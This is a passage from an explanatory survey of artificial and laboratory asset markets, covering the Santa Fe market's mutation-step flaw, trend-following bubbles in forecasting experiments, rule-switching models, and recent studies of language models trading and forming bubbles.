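LeBaron was more cautious. He wrote in 2002 that the effect of technical trading on the market's prices was still an open question. He also suspected that the dependence on learning speed might be an "Achilles heel" of this line of research. If calm or turbulence depends on a number that nobody can measure in real markets, the model can't predict which to expect. LeBaron had stopped working on the Santa Fe program in 1997 and built a new one. One reason was that rich and poor traders in the Santa Fe market had the same influence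 on the price, since wealth doesn't appear in the formula for the number of shares.

### Technical trading as a prisoner's dilemma

Shareen Joshi, Jeffrey Parker and Mark Bedau used the builders' own program to study which learning speed traders would choose and whether they would choose to use technical trading.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, Joshi and colleagues varied which traders had access to the technical signals. Each market had one trader whose access they set separately and 25 others who were all alike. They ran each of the four combinations of access 45 times for 300,000 periods, with renewal every 100 periods. The table shows the single trader's average final wealth in units of 10,000.

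| | The others use technical signals | The others do not |
|---|---|---|
| The single trader uses them | 113 | 154 |
| The single trader does not | 97 | 137 |

The single trader earns more by using technical signals whatever the others do, gaining 16 if they use them too and 17 if they don't. Every trader is in the same position, so all of them should use the signals, and each then earns 113, compared with 137 if nobody used them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

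Joshi and colleagues attribute the loss to the way technical trading changes prices. Traders who buy because the price has risen push it up further, so their forecasts come true for a while, and more traders adopt similar rules. Prices then become harder for everyone to forecast. When all traders had access to technical signals, price variability roughly doubled, and the correlation between price and fundamental value fell by about two-thirds. A single technical trader can profit from short trends without causing this damage.

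Joshi, Parker and Bedau (2002) later applied the same method to learning speed in *Financial Markets can be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria*. They fixed how often all traders but one renewed their rules and searched for the renewal interval that made the remaining trader richest. If the others renewed more often than every 100 periods, the remaining trader did best by renewing less often than they did, apparently because it could then use longer-term patterns that they missed. If the others renewed less often than every 100 periods, it did best by renewing more often than they did. Matching the others was best only when they renewed every 100 periods.

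If traders could choose how fast they learn, the market should therefore settle at a renewal interval of 100 periods, where prices vary more and everyone is poorer than in a market of slow learners. This would answer part of LeBaron's worry, because traders acting in their own interest would produce the turbulent market. But Joshi and colleagues inferred this outcome from many runs with fixed speeds, and they did not test whether traders choosing their own speed would reach it.

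### The flaw in the mutation step

Norman Ehrentreich, an economist at the University of Halle-Wittenberg in Germany, rewrote the Santa Fe program in another programming language. Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, reports that the mutation step had been adding signals to the traders' rules whether or not the signals were useful.

When the original program mutated a position that checked a signal, it switched the position to the opposite demand with probability one third and to "ignore" with probability two thirds. When it mutated an "ignore" position, it left the position unchanged with probability one third and made it check the signal with probability two thirds. The builders believed that these probabilities would keep the average number of checked signals constant, and they look balanced at first sight because the probability of switching between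 checking and ignoring is two thirds in both directions.

But most positions are "ignore" positions, so mutation can turn far more of them into checked signals than the other way around. Suppose a trader's new rules have 1,000 positions, of which 50, or 5%, check a signal. With a mutation rate of 3%, the program changes on average 1.5 of the 50 checked positions and 28.5 of the 950 others. Two thirds of the 1.5 become "ignore", a loss of one checked signal, and two thirds of the 28.5 become checked signals, a gain of 19. One mutation step therefore raises the number of checked signals from 50 to 68, or from 5% to 6.8% of all positions, whether or not the signals are useful.

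In general, if a share *P* of the positions checks a signal, then among the positions that mutate the share afterwards is

*P*/3 + 2(1 − *P*)/3 = (2 − *P*)/3

The share stops changing when (2 − *P*)/3 equals *P*, which happens at one half, where there are as many checked positions to lose as ignored positions to gain. A mutation rate of 3% slows the approach but leads to the same point. The share in the artificial market stayed far below one half because the penalty favored simpler rules and a clean-up step removed signals from rules that had not matched the market for a long time.

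The flaw explains why technical signals were more common in the fast markets. With renewal every 250 periods instead of every 1,000, the program mutates rules, and so adds signals, four times as often. The builders based their claim on a chart showing this difference between fast and slow markets, but the difference would appear even if the signals were worthless. The two control signals give a better test, because the flaw would add them just as readily.

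Ehrentreich gives further reasons to doubt that the signals had spread because they were useful. Even a very high penalty barely reduced their number in the original program. Faster learning raised the number gradually, with no threshold at which the market jumped from one type of behavior to another. Traders' rules contained about as many fundamental signals as technical ones. Traders also chose general rules much more often than rules that checked many signals.

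### What the correction changed

Ehrentreich wrote a new mutation step that keeps the share of checked signals constant on average. If 5% of a trader's positions check a signal, a mutated position checks one with a probability of 5%, whether or not it did before. Any increase in the share would then have to come from selection.

With this change, technical trading disappeared. Whatever the renewal interval, almost all traders eventually ignored every signal, both fundamental and technical, and forecast from the current price and dividend alone. A few were stuck for a long time with one or two signals that all their rules shared. Marimon and Sargent had predicted this.

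To test whether the new program could still learn from signals, Ehrentreich replaced the random dividend with one that jumped between levels in a regular cycle, so that the signals carried real information. The traders then used some of the signals, forecast better and became richer than traders without access to signals. Ehrentreich also put old and new traders into the same market, and neither group became richer than the other. In the original market, then, the signals seem to have neither helped the traders nor hurt them much.

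However, prices and trading volume did not become uniformly calm. The table compares the figures the builders published in 1999 for the original program with Ehrentreich's figures for the corrected one. The third row gives the share of runs in which a standard statistical test detected volatility clustering.

| Program and renewal interval | Standard deviation | Excess kurtosis | Runs with clustering | Shares traded per period |
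|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,000 periods | 2.135 | 0.072 | 44% | 0.355 |
| Original, 250 periods | 2.147 | 0.320 | 100% | 0.706 |
| Corrected, 1,000 periods | 2.084 | 0.004 | 20% | 0.244 |
| Corrected, 250 periods | 2.141 | 0.001 | 40% | 0.271 |
| Corrected, 20 periods | 2.229 | 0.050 | 48% | 0.876 |
| Corrected, 1 period | 3.397 | 9.046 | 100% | 1.359 |

At the builders' two speeds, the corrected market stays close to the benchmark. Volume rises only from 0.244 shares per period at the slower speed to 0.271 at the faster one, and there are no fat tails. With renewal every 20 periods, volume is more than three times that of the slow market, but the tails are still thin. Only renewal in every period produces strongly fat tails and clustering in all runs. At that speed, successive price errors are also strongly correlated, unlike in real markets, and Ehrentreich suspects that the economic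 structure of the model breaks down.

Ehrentreich concludes that the builders were "almost right, but for the wrong reason." The market can still be calm or turbulent depending on how fast the traders learn, but turbulence requires much faster learning than the builders thought. The turbulence can't come from technical signals, because the traders no longer use any.

The signals may still have contributed indirectly to turbulence in the original market. A rule that checks many signals seldom matches, so the traders often had only a few general rules to choose from and had to keep using them even when they forecast badly. Ehrentreich suggests that the corrected prices may be closer to the benchmark because traders with more matching rules are more likely to find a good one.

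The correction also weakens the case for a prisoner's dilemma. Ehrentreich found that traders with access to technical signals did slightly better than others, but only before the market reached equilibrium. Faster learners also gained an advantage only in this early phase. After that, the wealth of both groups grew at nearly the same rate, so an early lead can still show in final wealth after 300,000 periods. Ehrentreich thinks that Joshi and colleagues' result was probably a start-up effect of this kind.

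This explanation doesn't fully account for one result. In a typical run in which all traders had access to technical signals, Joshi and colleagues found that 80% of the checked signals were technical. Their version of the program had six technical and six fundamental signals, so if the mutation step added all signals equally, about half of the checked signals should have been technical. Their version also differed from Ehrentreich's in other details, so something besides the mutation step may have favored technical signals. The logic of the dilemma, in which each trader profits from a strategy that makes prices worse for all, doesn't depend on this program, but the Santa Fe market is no longer good evidence for it.

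### Genetic drift and the limits of the correction

Ehrentreich's account of the corrected market also changed. In the 2002 and 2004 papers, the traders discover that the signals are worthless and stop using them. *Selection, Genetic Drift, and Technical Trading* (2008), a chapter of Ehrentreich's book *Agent-Based Modeling*, instead treats the signals' disappearance as a side effect of genetic drift. In biology, genetic drift means that a trait in a small population can become universal or die out by chance, even if it neither helps nor harms.

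The same can happen among a trader's 100 rules. If only one rule checks a signal, and the signal doesn't affect the rule's accuracy, the rule still has about a 20% chance of being among the 20 that the next renewal discards. The signal is then gone unless a mutation brings it back. But in the corrected program, the chance that a mutation adds a signal equals the share of signals already present, so it shrinks as signals become rare, and a trader who has lost all technical signals by accident can never regain them.

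Ehrentreich had already seen signs of this in an experiment without any penalty for checking signals. Some traders ended up checking none of the signals of a given kind and others all of them, while the share checked across the whole market stayed constant. If traders had been learning whether the signals were useful, they should all have moved in the same direction. Instead, each trader's share wandered at random until it reached zero or one, where the mutation step held it. With even a small penalty, the wandering leads to zero.

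The original mutation step therefore increased the use of signals, and the corrected one can trap it at zero. Ehrentreich considered keeping a minimum chance of adding a signal, which would remove the trap, but left it out to show the pull toward zero more clearly. The test with the cyclical dividend is still good evidence that traders use signals that help. But the complete absence of signals in the ordinary market is weak evidence that traders have judged them worthless, because chance and a small penalty are enough to remove them.

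*Agent-Based Modeling* concludes more broadly that when selection is weak, evolution can't guarantee that only the fittest trading rules survive. Technical trading might then persist in real markets even though it earns nothing extra, because it costs its users too little to drive them out. On this view, technical traders can exist even when prices are efficient, so their presence doesn't show that technical trading works.

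LeBaron, whose comments Ehrentreich acknowledges in both papers, later accepted that there was a strong case that the new mutation step was the more sensible model of learning. He also accepted that the traders' preference for technical strategies had depended on the original program's mutation step.

By the usual definition, the technical trading in the original market looked emergent. The traders' first rules checked technical signals only at random, and nobody had told the traders to use more of them. Yet the main cause of the increase was a line of code in the procedure that created new rules. An unintended pattern can come from the agents' interaction or from an unnoticed programming mistake, and the two can't be told apart by watching the market. Varying the parameters did not reveal the cause, because every version the builders tried contained the faulty step.

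The builders' two checks of the program could not have revealed the mistake either. The first fixed all the rules in advance, so no mutation took place, and the second tested only whether traders learned the right *a* and *b*. The builders could have checked the signals by giving traders prices without any pattern and counting how many signals were left in their rules after many renewals. Ehrentreich found the mistake by reading the builders' code, which they had made available to other researchers. He recommends that all modelers publish their code along with a record of their design decisions. The journal version of the correction, *Technical trading in the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market revisited* (2006), appeared ten years after the paper that described the technical trading as robust.

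## How trend-following forecasts create a bubble

The bubbles in the Santa Fe market were so small that its builders had to enlarge them on a separate chart. People produced far larger bubbles in a simpler market run by Hommes and colleagues, where six participants forecast a share price. The price reached up to 15 times the fundamental value, although the participants knew the dividend and the interest rate and had no news to react to. They could not see each other's forecasts, so they could influence one another only through the price.

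### How a forecast raises the price it predicts

The price in this market is the average forecast of tomorrow's price plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1. If everyone then keeps forecasting the last price they have seen, the price falls to 96.3 and then 94.6. The shared error corrects itself slowly, with the price's excess over 60 taking about 14 periods to halve.

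Forecasts of growth can instead make the price rise faster than expected. Participants forecast tomorrow's price before they know today's, so they have to look two periods ahead. Suppose the last known price is 100 and everyone expects growth of 10% per period, which means 110 today and 121 tomorrow. The formula turns the forecast of 121 into a price of 118.1 today. The price has risen as the participants expected, but by 18% instead of 10%. If they now extrapolate 18% for two periods, they forecast 164.7, and the next price is 159.7, a rise of 35%.

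Bao and colleagues describe a simpler trend rule, in which people forecast the next price by adding a multiple γ of the last price change to the last price. If the first two prices are 50 and 55 and everyone uses a γ of 0.4, the next prices are 57.1, 58.1 and 58.5, and the price gradually rises to 60. With a γ of 1.3, the next prices are 61.4, 69.3 and 78.6, and the price passes 100 in the seventh period. In this market, the price settles if γ is below 1.05 but not if it is above.

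The bubble with a γ of 1.3 also ends by itself, because the formula's pull toward 60 grows as the price moves away from 60. In period 14 the price is 177.0, after a rise of 5.3. People forecast a further rise of 1.3 times that, or 6.9, but the formula takes off 5.9, so the price rises by only 1.0. The next forecast adds only 1.3, which is too little to offset the pull, and the price falls to 173.6. The same rule then extrapolates the fall, without any bad news or change in how people forecast.

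### Positive and negative feedback

Higher forecasts raise the price in the share market, which is positive feedback, and lower it in the crop market of Heemeijer and colleagues, which is negative feedback. When everyone's forecast is too high, the share price comes out nearly as high, so the forecasters are almost right. In the crop market the price falls, so they are badly wrong, and trend followers soon learn that their rule fails.

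The first report on this experiment found that people in the six crop markets disagreed at first, and a majority of forecasts typically did not come within 5% of the price until period 8. The price then stayed close to 60. In the seven share markets, forecasts reached that accuracy by period 4, but the price moved slowly up and down around 60, and in two of the markets it mostly stayed above it. Participants in both kinds of market still earned close to the maximum. Because they were paid for accuracy and their forecasts were already accurate, people in the share markets had little reason to move toward the fundamental value.

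Their errors didn't cancel out the way Muth's original version of rational expectations predicts. In both kinds of market, an average of more than 60% of the squared forecasting error came from the whole group missing the price in the same direction, and the rest came from differences between its members.

Two features of the design limit what the comparison can show. Participants could only enter forecasts between 0 and 100, which ruled out large bubbles. Heemeijer and colleagues also chose the formulas so that both markets would settle down if everyone forecast the last price. Negative feedback alone doesn't guarantee that. Hommes (2005) shows in *Heterogeneous Agent Models* that if everyone in a crop market expects the last price to continue, and producers respond to price more strongly than consumers do, price swings grow each period.

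### The bubbles of 2008

The 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues allowed much higher forecasts. The program rejected only forecasts above 1,000, and participants learned of this limit when they exceeded it. Five of the six groups produced bubbles. The price usually rose slowly for 15 to 20 periods before it rose sharply, and it peaked between periods 22 and 38.

Bao and colleagues later calculated how far each group's price was from the fundamental value and how fast the first large bubble grew. They measured growth as the average increase per period in the price's excess over 60.

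| Group | Average distance of the price from 60 | Growth of the excess per period | Periods measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | no clear bubble | – |
| 2 | 220 | 25% | 6–27 |
| 3 | 130 | 34% | 6–29 |
| 4 | 256 | 36% | 6–21 |
| 5 | 129 | 105% | 29–37 |
| 6 | 144 | 36% | 22–28 |

The limit of 1,000 on forecasts stopped the largest bubbles. If everyone forecasts 1,000, the price is 955, the highest it can reach. If everyone then forecasts 955, the price falls to 913, and trend followers extrapolate that drop. Some of the smaller bubbles turned before they came near the limit, so the limit explains the height of the largest peaks better than why bubbles end.

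Before they had seen any price, 69% of participants forecast a higher price for the second period than for the first. Bao and colleagues estimated a forecasting rule for each participant. Nearly all the rules used the last price, and three quarters also used the price before it. Every rule that used only these two prices followed the trend.

With only six people in each market, a few confused participants might have caused the bubbles. To check this, Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of 21 to 32. Large bubbles formed in six of the seven markets. Those that started immediately peaked between periods 13 and 16, earlier than in the small groups, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

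In the seventh market, the price stayed below 100 and settled around 55. The instructions had said the price would probably be between 0 and 100 in the first two periods, and about half of this group seem to have mistaken that for a lasting limit, which kept the price close to its fundamental value.

Individual participants who saw that the price was wrong could do little to correct it. One participant in the calm market worked out that the asset was worth 60 and forecast that price twice, but stopped when the actual price was lower. Another, in a group of 24, tried to end a bubble by forecasting zero. If the others forecast 800, one forecast of zero lowers the price by only about 32.

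A more serious objection is that forecasters in this market have nothing at stake when the price crashes. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, point out that participants put no money of their own into the share and earn more by guessing the other forecasts than by calculating its value. But Bao and colleagues report that bubbles formed even more easily in a later experiment where participants chose how much to trade and received the profits. They also cite double auctions with 244 to 310 students, all of which produced a large bubble and a crash even though the experimenters announced the share's fundamental value in every round.

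### Telling a speculative bubble from a rational one

Everyone can forecast correctly while the price rises far above 60 if the excess over 60 grows by exactly 5% per period, as in the earlier example of a price growing from 75 to 232. A high price alone therefore doesn't prove that people forecast badly, and the test for a speculative bubble is how fast the excess grows.

The 5% limit follows from the price formula. A price of 100 today means the average forecast for tomorrow was 102, because (102 + 3) / 1.05 is 100. If tomorrow's price is 102, the forecasters were right on average, and the excess has grown from 40 to 42, or 5%. In group 3, the excess grew by 34% per period. At that rate, an excess of 40 grows to 53.6, so the price rises to 113.6 and the average forecast of 102 is 11.6 too low.

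Since a forecast that misses by 7 or more earns nothing, the average forecaster in such a bubble stops earning once the price passes about 84. In the six large groups with big bubbles, nobody earned more than €3.60 from forecasting, out of a possible €25. The bubbles kept growing even though almost nobody was earning money, because each person's best response to having forecast too low was to forecast higher.

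Bao and colleagues found growth significantly above 5% in all five small groups with bubbles. The result is weak for group 5, which Hommes and colleagues had originally judged compatible with a rational bubble. It rests on nine periods, only narrowly passes the usual significance threshold, and starts from a price just above 60, where a small rise is a large percentage of the excess. In the other four groups, growth was 25% or more, so it is hard to dispute that it exceeded 5%.

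Hüsler and colleagues asked a further question, which was whether the growth rate itself rises during a bubble. They fitted the formula

growth rate of the excess = *a* + *b* × last excess

to groups 2, 3 and 4, since the bubbles in groups 5 and 6 were too short. If *b* is zero, the excess grows at a constant rate. If *b* is positive, a higher price brings faster growth. In their illustration, two bubbles start with an excess of 60 and grow at about 10% per period, one of them with a small positive *b*. They are almost indistinguishable for ten periods, but after 23 periods the excess is 537 with constant growth and 739 with the positive *b*.

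In the three groups, growth was roughly constant early on, and *b* became significantly positive later in the bubble. A formula in which growth depends on the last growth rate instead of the last price fitted less well. Hüsler and colleagues conclude that people anchored their expectations on the price level. The evidence for this comes from three bubbles of about 20 periods each, and the result depends on which stretch of the bubble the formula is fitted to, so the reason for the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself.

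### When traders switch to the rule that has done better

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that irrational speculators, such as trend followers, lose money to traders who know what an asset is worth, and so disappear. Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, built a market in which this could happen, because traders move to whichever forecasting rule has recently earned more. Under the switching formula given earlier, each rule's share of the traders is proportional to exp(β × profit), where β is the intensity of choice. When β is zero, traders ignore profit and every rule has the same share. As β grows without limit, all traders choose the rule that did best last time.

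In the simplest version, traders choose between two rules. Value investors expect the price to return to its fundamental value, and they pay 1 per period for their research. Trend followers pay nothing and expect the price to be 1.2 times as far from the fundamental value as it last was. The interest rate is 10%. The price then moves according to

new distance from value = share of trend followers × 1.2 / 1.1 × old distance

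The price's distance from its fundamental value shrinks if fewer than 91.7% of traders follow the trend, and grows if more do. Near that value, both rules give almost the same forecast, so research brings no extra profit and value investors are worse off by its cost. With a β of 2, 88% of traders then follow the trend, and the distance shrinks by 4% each period. With a β of 3, 95% follow it, and the distance grows by 4% each period, so the market is unstable because too few traders still pay for research.

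The distance does not grow forever. An overpriced share earns less than savings do, so value investors who bet against it make a profit, and at some distance this profit covers enough of the research cost to bring traders back. Hommes traces what happens as β rises:

- Below about 2.4, the price returns to the fundamental value.
- Above that, it settles at a constant level either above or below the fundamental value.
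- From about 3.3, it cycles around one of these two levels.
- At still higher values, it becomes chaotic, which means that it never repeats itself and that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different path.

With small random disturbances added, the price jumps between long phases above and below the fundamental value. In this model, traders who respond more strongly to profit make the market less orderly.

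If trend followers expect the price's distance from its fundamental value to grow by less than the interest rate, the price always returns to that value, however readily traders switch forecasting rules. If they expect the distance to grow by more than 21%, the price may grow without limit.

The result also holds without research costs. Hommes describes a version with free information, where value investors compete with optimists, who always expect a price above the fundamental value, and pessimists, who always expect one below it. When β is high, the price moves in cycles and no group drives out the others. In the limit of very large β, the cycle lasts four periods and all three groups earn the same average profit. Adding trend followers turns the regular cycles into chaos. Traders in these versions judge a rule only by its latest profit, but Brock and Hommes later found much the same when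 traders remembered profits for longer.

### Whether people switch in this way

Nobody can observe β directly in a real market, which is the same weakness LeBaron saw in the learning speed of the Santa Fe market. But in the laboratory, Bao and colleagues could check whether the switching formula describes what people did. They used a version that scores rules by forecasting error instead of profit and lets only 10% of traders reconsider their rule each period. Of its four rules, one adjusts its last forecast toward the last price, two follow the trend with γ values of 0.4 and 1.3, and the fourth follows the trend from an anchor halfway between the last price and the average of all past prices.

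Each rule started with a quarter of the traders. In the large groups with big bubbles, the strong trend rule's share rose to 80% or more during the first bubble. It failed to predict the downturn when the market crashed, and the fourth rule, which does better in a market that swings up and down, became the most common.

Bao and colleagues used settings from earlier work without tuning them to the new data, and the model's squared error was still 22% to 56% lower than that of the best single rule in all seven markets. When they fixed the share of each rule so that nobody could switch, the four rules together did worse than the best single rule in six of the seven markets. This is good evidence that switching matters, not only the variety of rules.

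The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the model received the real prices each period and had to predict only the next one. Even so, its prices rose too slowly in the bubbles and fell too slowly in the crashes. Run by itself for 50 periods, the model produced a series of large bubbles like those in the experiment, but Bao and colleagues had to find suitable starting conditions by trial and error. They chose first prices of 30 and 80, with 99% of traders following the strong trend. They could not reproduce the one market in which a small bubble preceded large ones.

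## Language models as traders: stable markets, bubbles and mixed groups

The switching model that Bao and colleagues tested chooses among four forecasting rules that economists specified beforehand. A language model has no such list, and nobody can predict whether its forecasts will follow trends, stay at the fundamental value or do something else. Saxena and colleagues put 15 language models into the 2008 share market and found all of these behaviors.

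Saxena and colleagues ran 6 to 20 markets for each of 15 models, with six copies of the same model trading for 50 periods in each market. They counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. They describe two of the models, Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, as frontier models, but AI companies have since released much stronger ones. The results therefore apply to the models tested, not to language models in general.

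### Fifteen models in one market

Five models formed bubbles. The table compares them with the six human groups of the original experiment. The last two columns cover only the markets with a bubble.

| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average highest price | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
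| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think (Allen Institute for AI) | 17 of 17 | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |

Qwen3-14B came closest to the human groups overall, but its bubbles rose more than twice as fast and took more than twice as long to deflate. Qwen3-32B was the only model that formed bubbles in some runs and not in others.

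Nearly all the bubbles of o3-mini and the two Qwen models grew significantly faster than the 5% per period that a rational bubble allows. Only one of o3's six bubbles did, probably because o3's prices rose so abruptly that there were too few periods for a significant result. The other five are still unlikely to have been rational. At 5% per period, the price's excess over 60 grows by only about half in eight periods, so a rational bubble that peaked at 810 would have had to start at about 570.

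Seven models formed no bubbles but did not forecast well. They were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, OLMO-Instruct, and two small models derived from DeepSeek's R1. Average prices in their markets ranged from 4% below the fundamental value to 26% above it. In statistical tests, at least 79% of each model's copies made biased forecasts, compared with 69% of people. Rational expectations rule out such bias.

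Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini kept the price at or very near 60. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 in every period of all six markets.

### Ability and aggressive forecasts

Saxena and colleagues propose that bubbles come from models of moderate ability. These models can extrapolate an accelerating price, but they either do not work out what the share is worth or do not rely on the answer. The researchers measured ability by average scores on three tests, covering expert-level questions, competition mathematics and scientific programming.

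They also measured how aggressively each model extrapolates. Every model saw the same six prices, which rose by increasing amounts from 53.65 to 67.47, and had to forecast the price two periods later. Adding the last rise twice gives 75.4, and applying the last percentage rise twice gives 76.2. The difference is small at first, but the percentage method adds a larger amount every period, so it can feed an accelerating bubble.

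Models with low ability and cautious forecasts formed no bubbles. Models with high ability generally forecast 60 in the market, even if they had extrapolated aggressively in the test. The bubbles came from models of intermediate ability that extrapolated aggressively. The models' written justifications fit this pattern: in markets with bubbles, they mentioned growth rates or curves more often and a fundamental value less often. GPT-4.1 was an exception, because it often described extrapolating from growth rates or curves but then toned down its forecasts, and its markets stayed near 60.

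Because these models differ in many ways, Saxena and colleagues also tested a single model, Qwen3-14B, with and without the reasoning text it generates before answering. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off, although 90% of the copies without reasoning still made biased forecasts. In another 40 markets without reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to model curves and growth rates in the price, and bubbles formed in 52% of them. That instruction also told the model to think step by step, so it changed more than the forecasting method.

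The experiment with the switch is good evidence that a weak forecaster can start forming bubbles when it reasons more. It doesn't show that still more ability removes the bubbles. That part of the explanation rests on the comparison between models, and o3 fits it poorly because Saxena and colleagues count o3 among the frontier or near-frontier models, yet it formed a bubble in every run.

### Six different models in one market

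When each model traded only with copies of itself, every model except Qwen3-32B either always formed bubbles or never did. Saxena and colleagues then put six of the models in one market. In the single-model markets, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles, Gemma and R1-Llama had never formed them but had made biased forecasts, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had stayed at or near 60.

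Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, although only two of the six traders were bubble-forming models. In 15 of these runs the turbulence came in the first half, in five it lasted throughout, and in six it came in the second half, after 25 relatively quiet periods. Of the 24 runs without a bubble, 15 were calm and nine had noticeable price swings.

The price formula shows how a minority can have this effect. Suppose the two bubble-forming models forecast 84 and the other four forecast 60. The price is then 67.6, so a forecast of 60 misses by 7.6 and earns nothing, which gives those four a reason to forecast higher. The prices confirm that the others did change their forecasts, because they rose well above 655. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had stayed at 60, the price could not have passed about 655, even with the remaining four models forecasting the maximum of 1,000.

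The variety of outcomes seems to come more from the mixture of models than from randomness in their answers, which a setting called temperature controls. When Saxena and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, bubbles still formed in seven of 17 runs, and at 0.3 they formed in 11 of 20. Only the late bubbles disappeared at the lower settings.

However, the 50 runs all used the same mixture. Markets of five Qwen3-14B traders and one other model formed a bubble every time, so mixing models does not always make the outcome unpredictable. How often bubbles form probably depends on which models are in the market and how many of each there are.

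### One stronger model among trend followers

A forecast of 60 is right only if the other traders forecast 60 too. If five traders forecast 500 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is 409 and the sixth misses by 349. The sixth trader's best forecast is 475, because the price is then also 475. A trader who understands the market perfectly should therefore join a bubble that the others are creating.

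Saxena and colleagues tested stronger models in this position by placing one among five Qwen3-14B traders. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash began by forecasting 60 and abandoned that forecast when the announced prices moved away from it. This resembles the switching between forecasting rules that Brock and Hommes described, except that nobody had given the models the rules. The table shows average earnings per period, out of a possible 1,300, and the shape of the bubbles.

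| Sixth trader | Its earnings | Earnings of the Qwen3-14B traders | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

The two models adapted differently. GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted from forecasting the fundamental value to blending value and trend, and finally to extrapolating the trend alone. Its cautious forecasts slowed the price rise, but it earned less than the trend followers in its markets. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to justify its forecasts by predicting what the other traders would forecast, and it set its own forecasts accordingly. It earned more than any other trader in its markets, and the bubbles rose and burst faster.

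GPT-5 Mini damped the swings only by delaying bubbles, and it did not prevent any of them. Prices also took slightly longer to halve than in a market of Qwen3-14B alone. One trader contributes only a sixth of the average forecast, so its influence is limited.

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had looked almost perfectly rational among their own copies, so testing either model alone or with identical copies would not have revealed that it would help drive up a bubble in a mixed group. The agent that earns the most can also make the market less stable, as Gemini-3-Flash did, but two models are too few to say how common this is.

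### An auction in which every trader knows the value

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had language models trade shares rather than only make forecasts. Each of the 20 traders, all copies of one model, began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After 20 rounds, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The fundamental value was therefore 14 throughout, which is the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the 5% interest rate. The experimenters told the traders this value and instructed them to be rational and maximize their wealth.

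The market was an open-call auction. All traders submitted their orders at once, and the program set the single price at which the most shares changed hands. Averaged over all markets, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back. Trading was heaviest around the peak.

The 14 models behind this average differed greatly. Ouyang and Sui report the average squared gap between the price and 14. Its square root, which gives the typical gap, was 0.03 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.2 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but 5.3 for GPT-4o, 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 10.3 for GPT-4o Mini and 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B is the direct predecessor of Llama 3.3 70B and has the same size, so a model's susceptibility to bubbles can change greatly from one version to the next.

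Before each order, the traders also forecast the price for the current round and for 2, 5 and 10 rounds later. A 10% price rise in the latest round raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about four to six percentage points. Older price changes had less influence on these ten-round forecasts. Traders who forecast a rise also bought, which pushed the price up and led them to forecast further rises.

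Language models' orders follow their forecasts much more closely than people's do, judging by research on retail investors that Ouyang and Sui cite. Ouyang and Sui suggest this is because the model writes its forecast just before its orders in the same reply, so the forecast influences the orders. If so, the link is partly a result of how the experimenters structured the reply.

The traders also explained their plans in writing, and another language model scored these texts for 20 ideas from the research on bubbles. When the price was above 14, the texts scored higher on two of these ideas, following momentum and buying an overpriced share to resell it at a higher price. As in the human experiments, traders paid more than the share's value even though they knew it.

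Ouyang and Sui go too far when they conclude that the models do not anchor their forecasts to the fundamental value. Their statistics pool all the models, and several priced the share almost exactly at its fundamental value of 14. They also report a disposition effect, the human habit of selling winners too early and keeping losers too long. Traders were about four percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid. But the analysis set the purchase price of the first shares at 14, so a trader with a gain often held a share priced above its fundamental value, which is a good reason to sell.

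### Why earlier experiments found calm markets

A year earlier, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *LLM Trading*, using almost the same auction. They ran 30 rounds with 20 copies of one model and compared the results with 19 human markets. By the same measure, the average price in the human markets was typically 20.7 away from 14, compared with 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 for a time, which the human markets never did. They concluded that language models are too rational to stand in for human subjects.

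Even so, one of their three mixed markets, with four copies of each of six models, formed a noticeable bubble, though it peaked lower than the human bubbles.

Newer models can't be the whole reason for the disagreement, because two models appear in both studies. In Ouyang and Sui's auction, the gap was 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 for GPT-4o, about six times as large as in Henning and colleagues' study. Henning and colleagues limited orders to prices within 20% of the current market price, which slows price rises. But people trading under the same limit still produced large bubbles, so the limit alone does not make a market calm. The instructions also differed, and Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model. Nobody has shown which difference matters most, so a figure from either study describes a model in a particular set-up, not a fixed property of the model.

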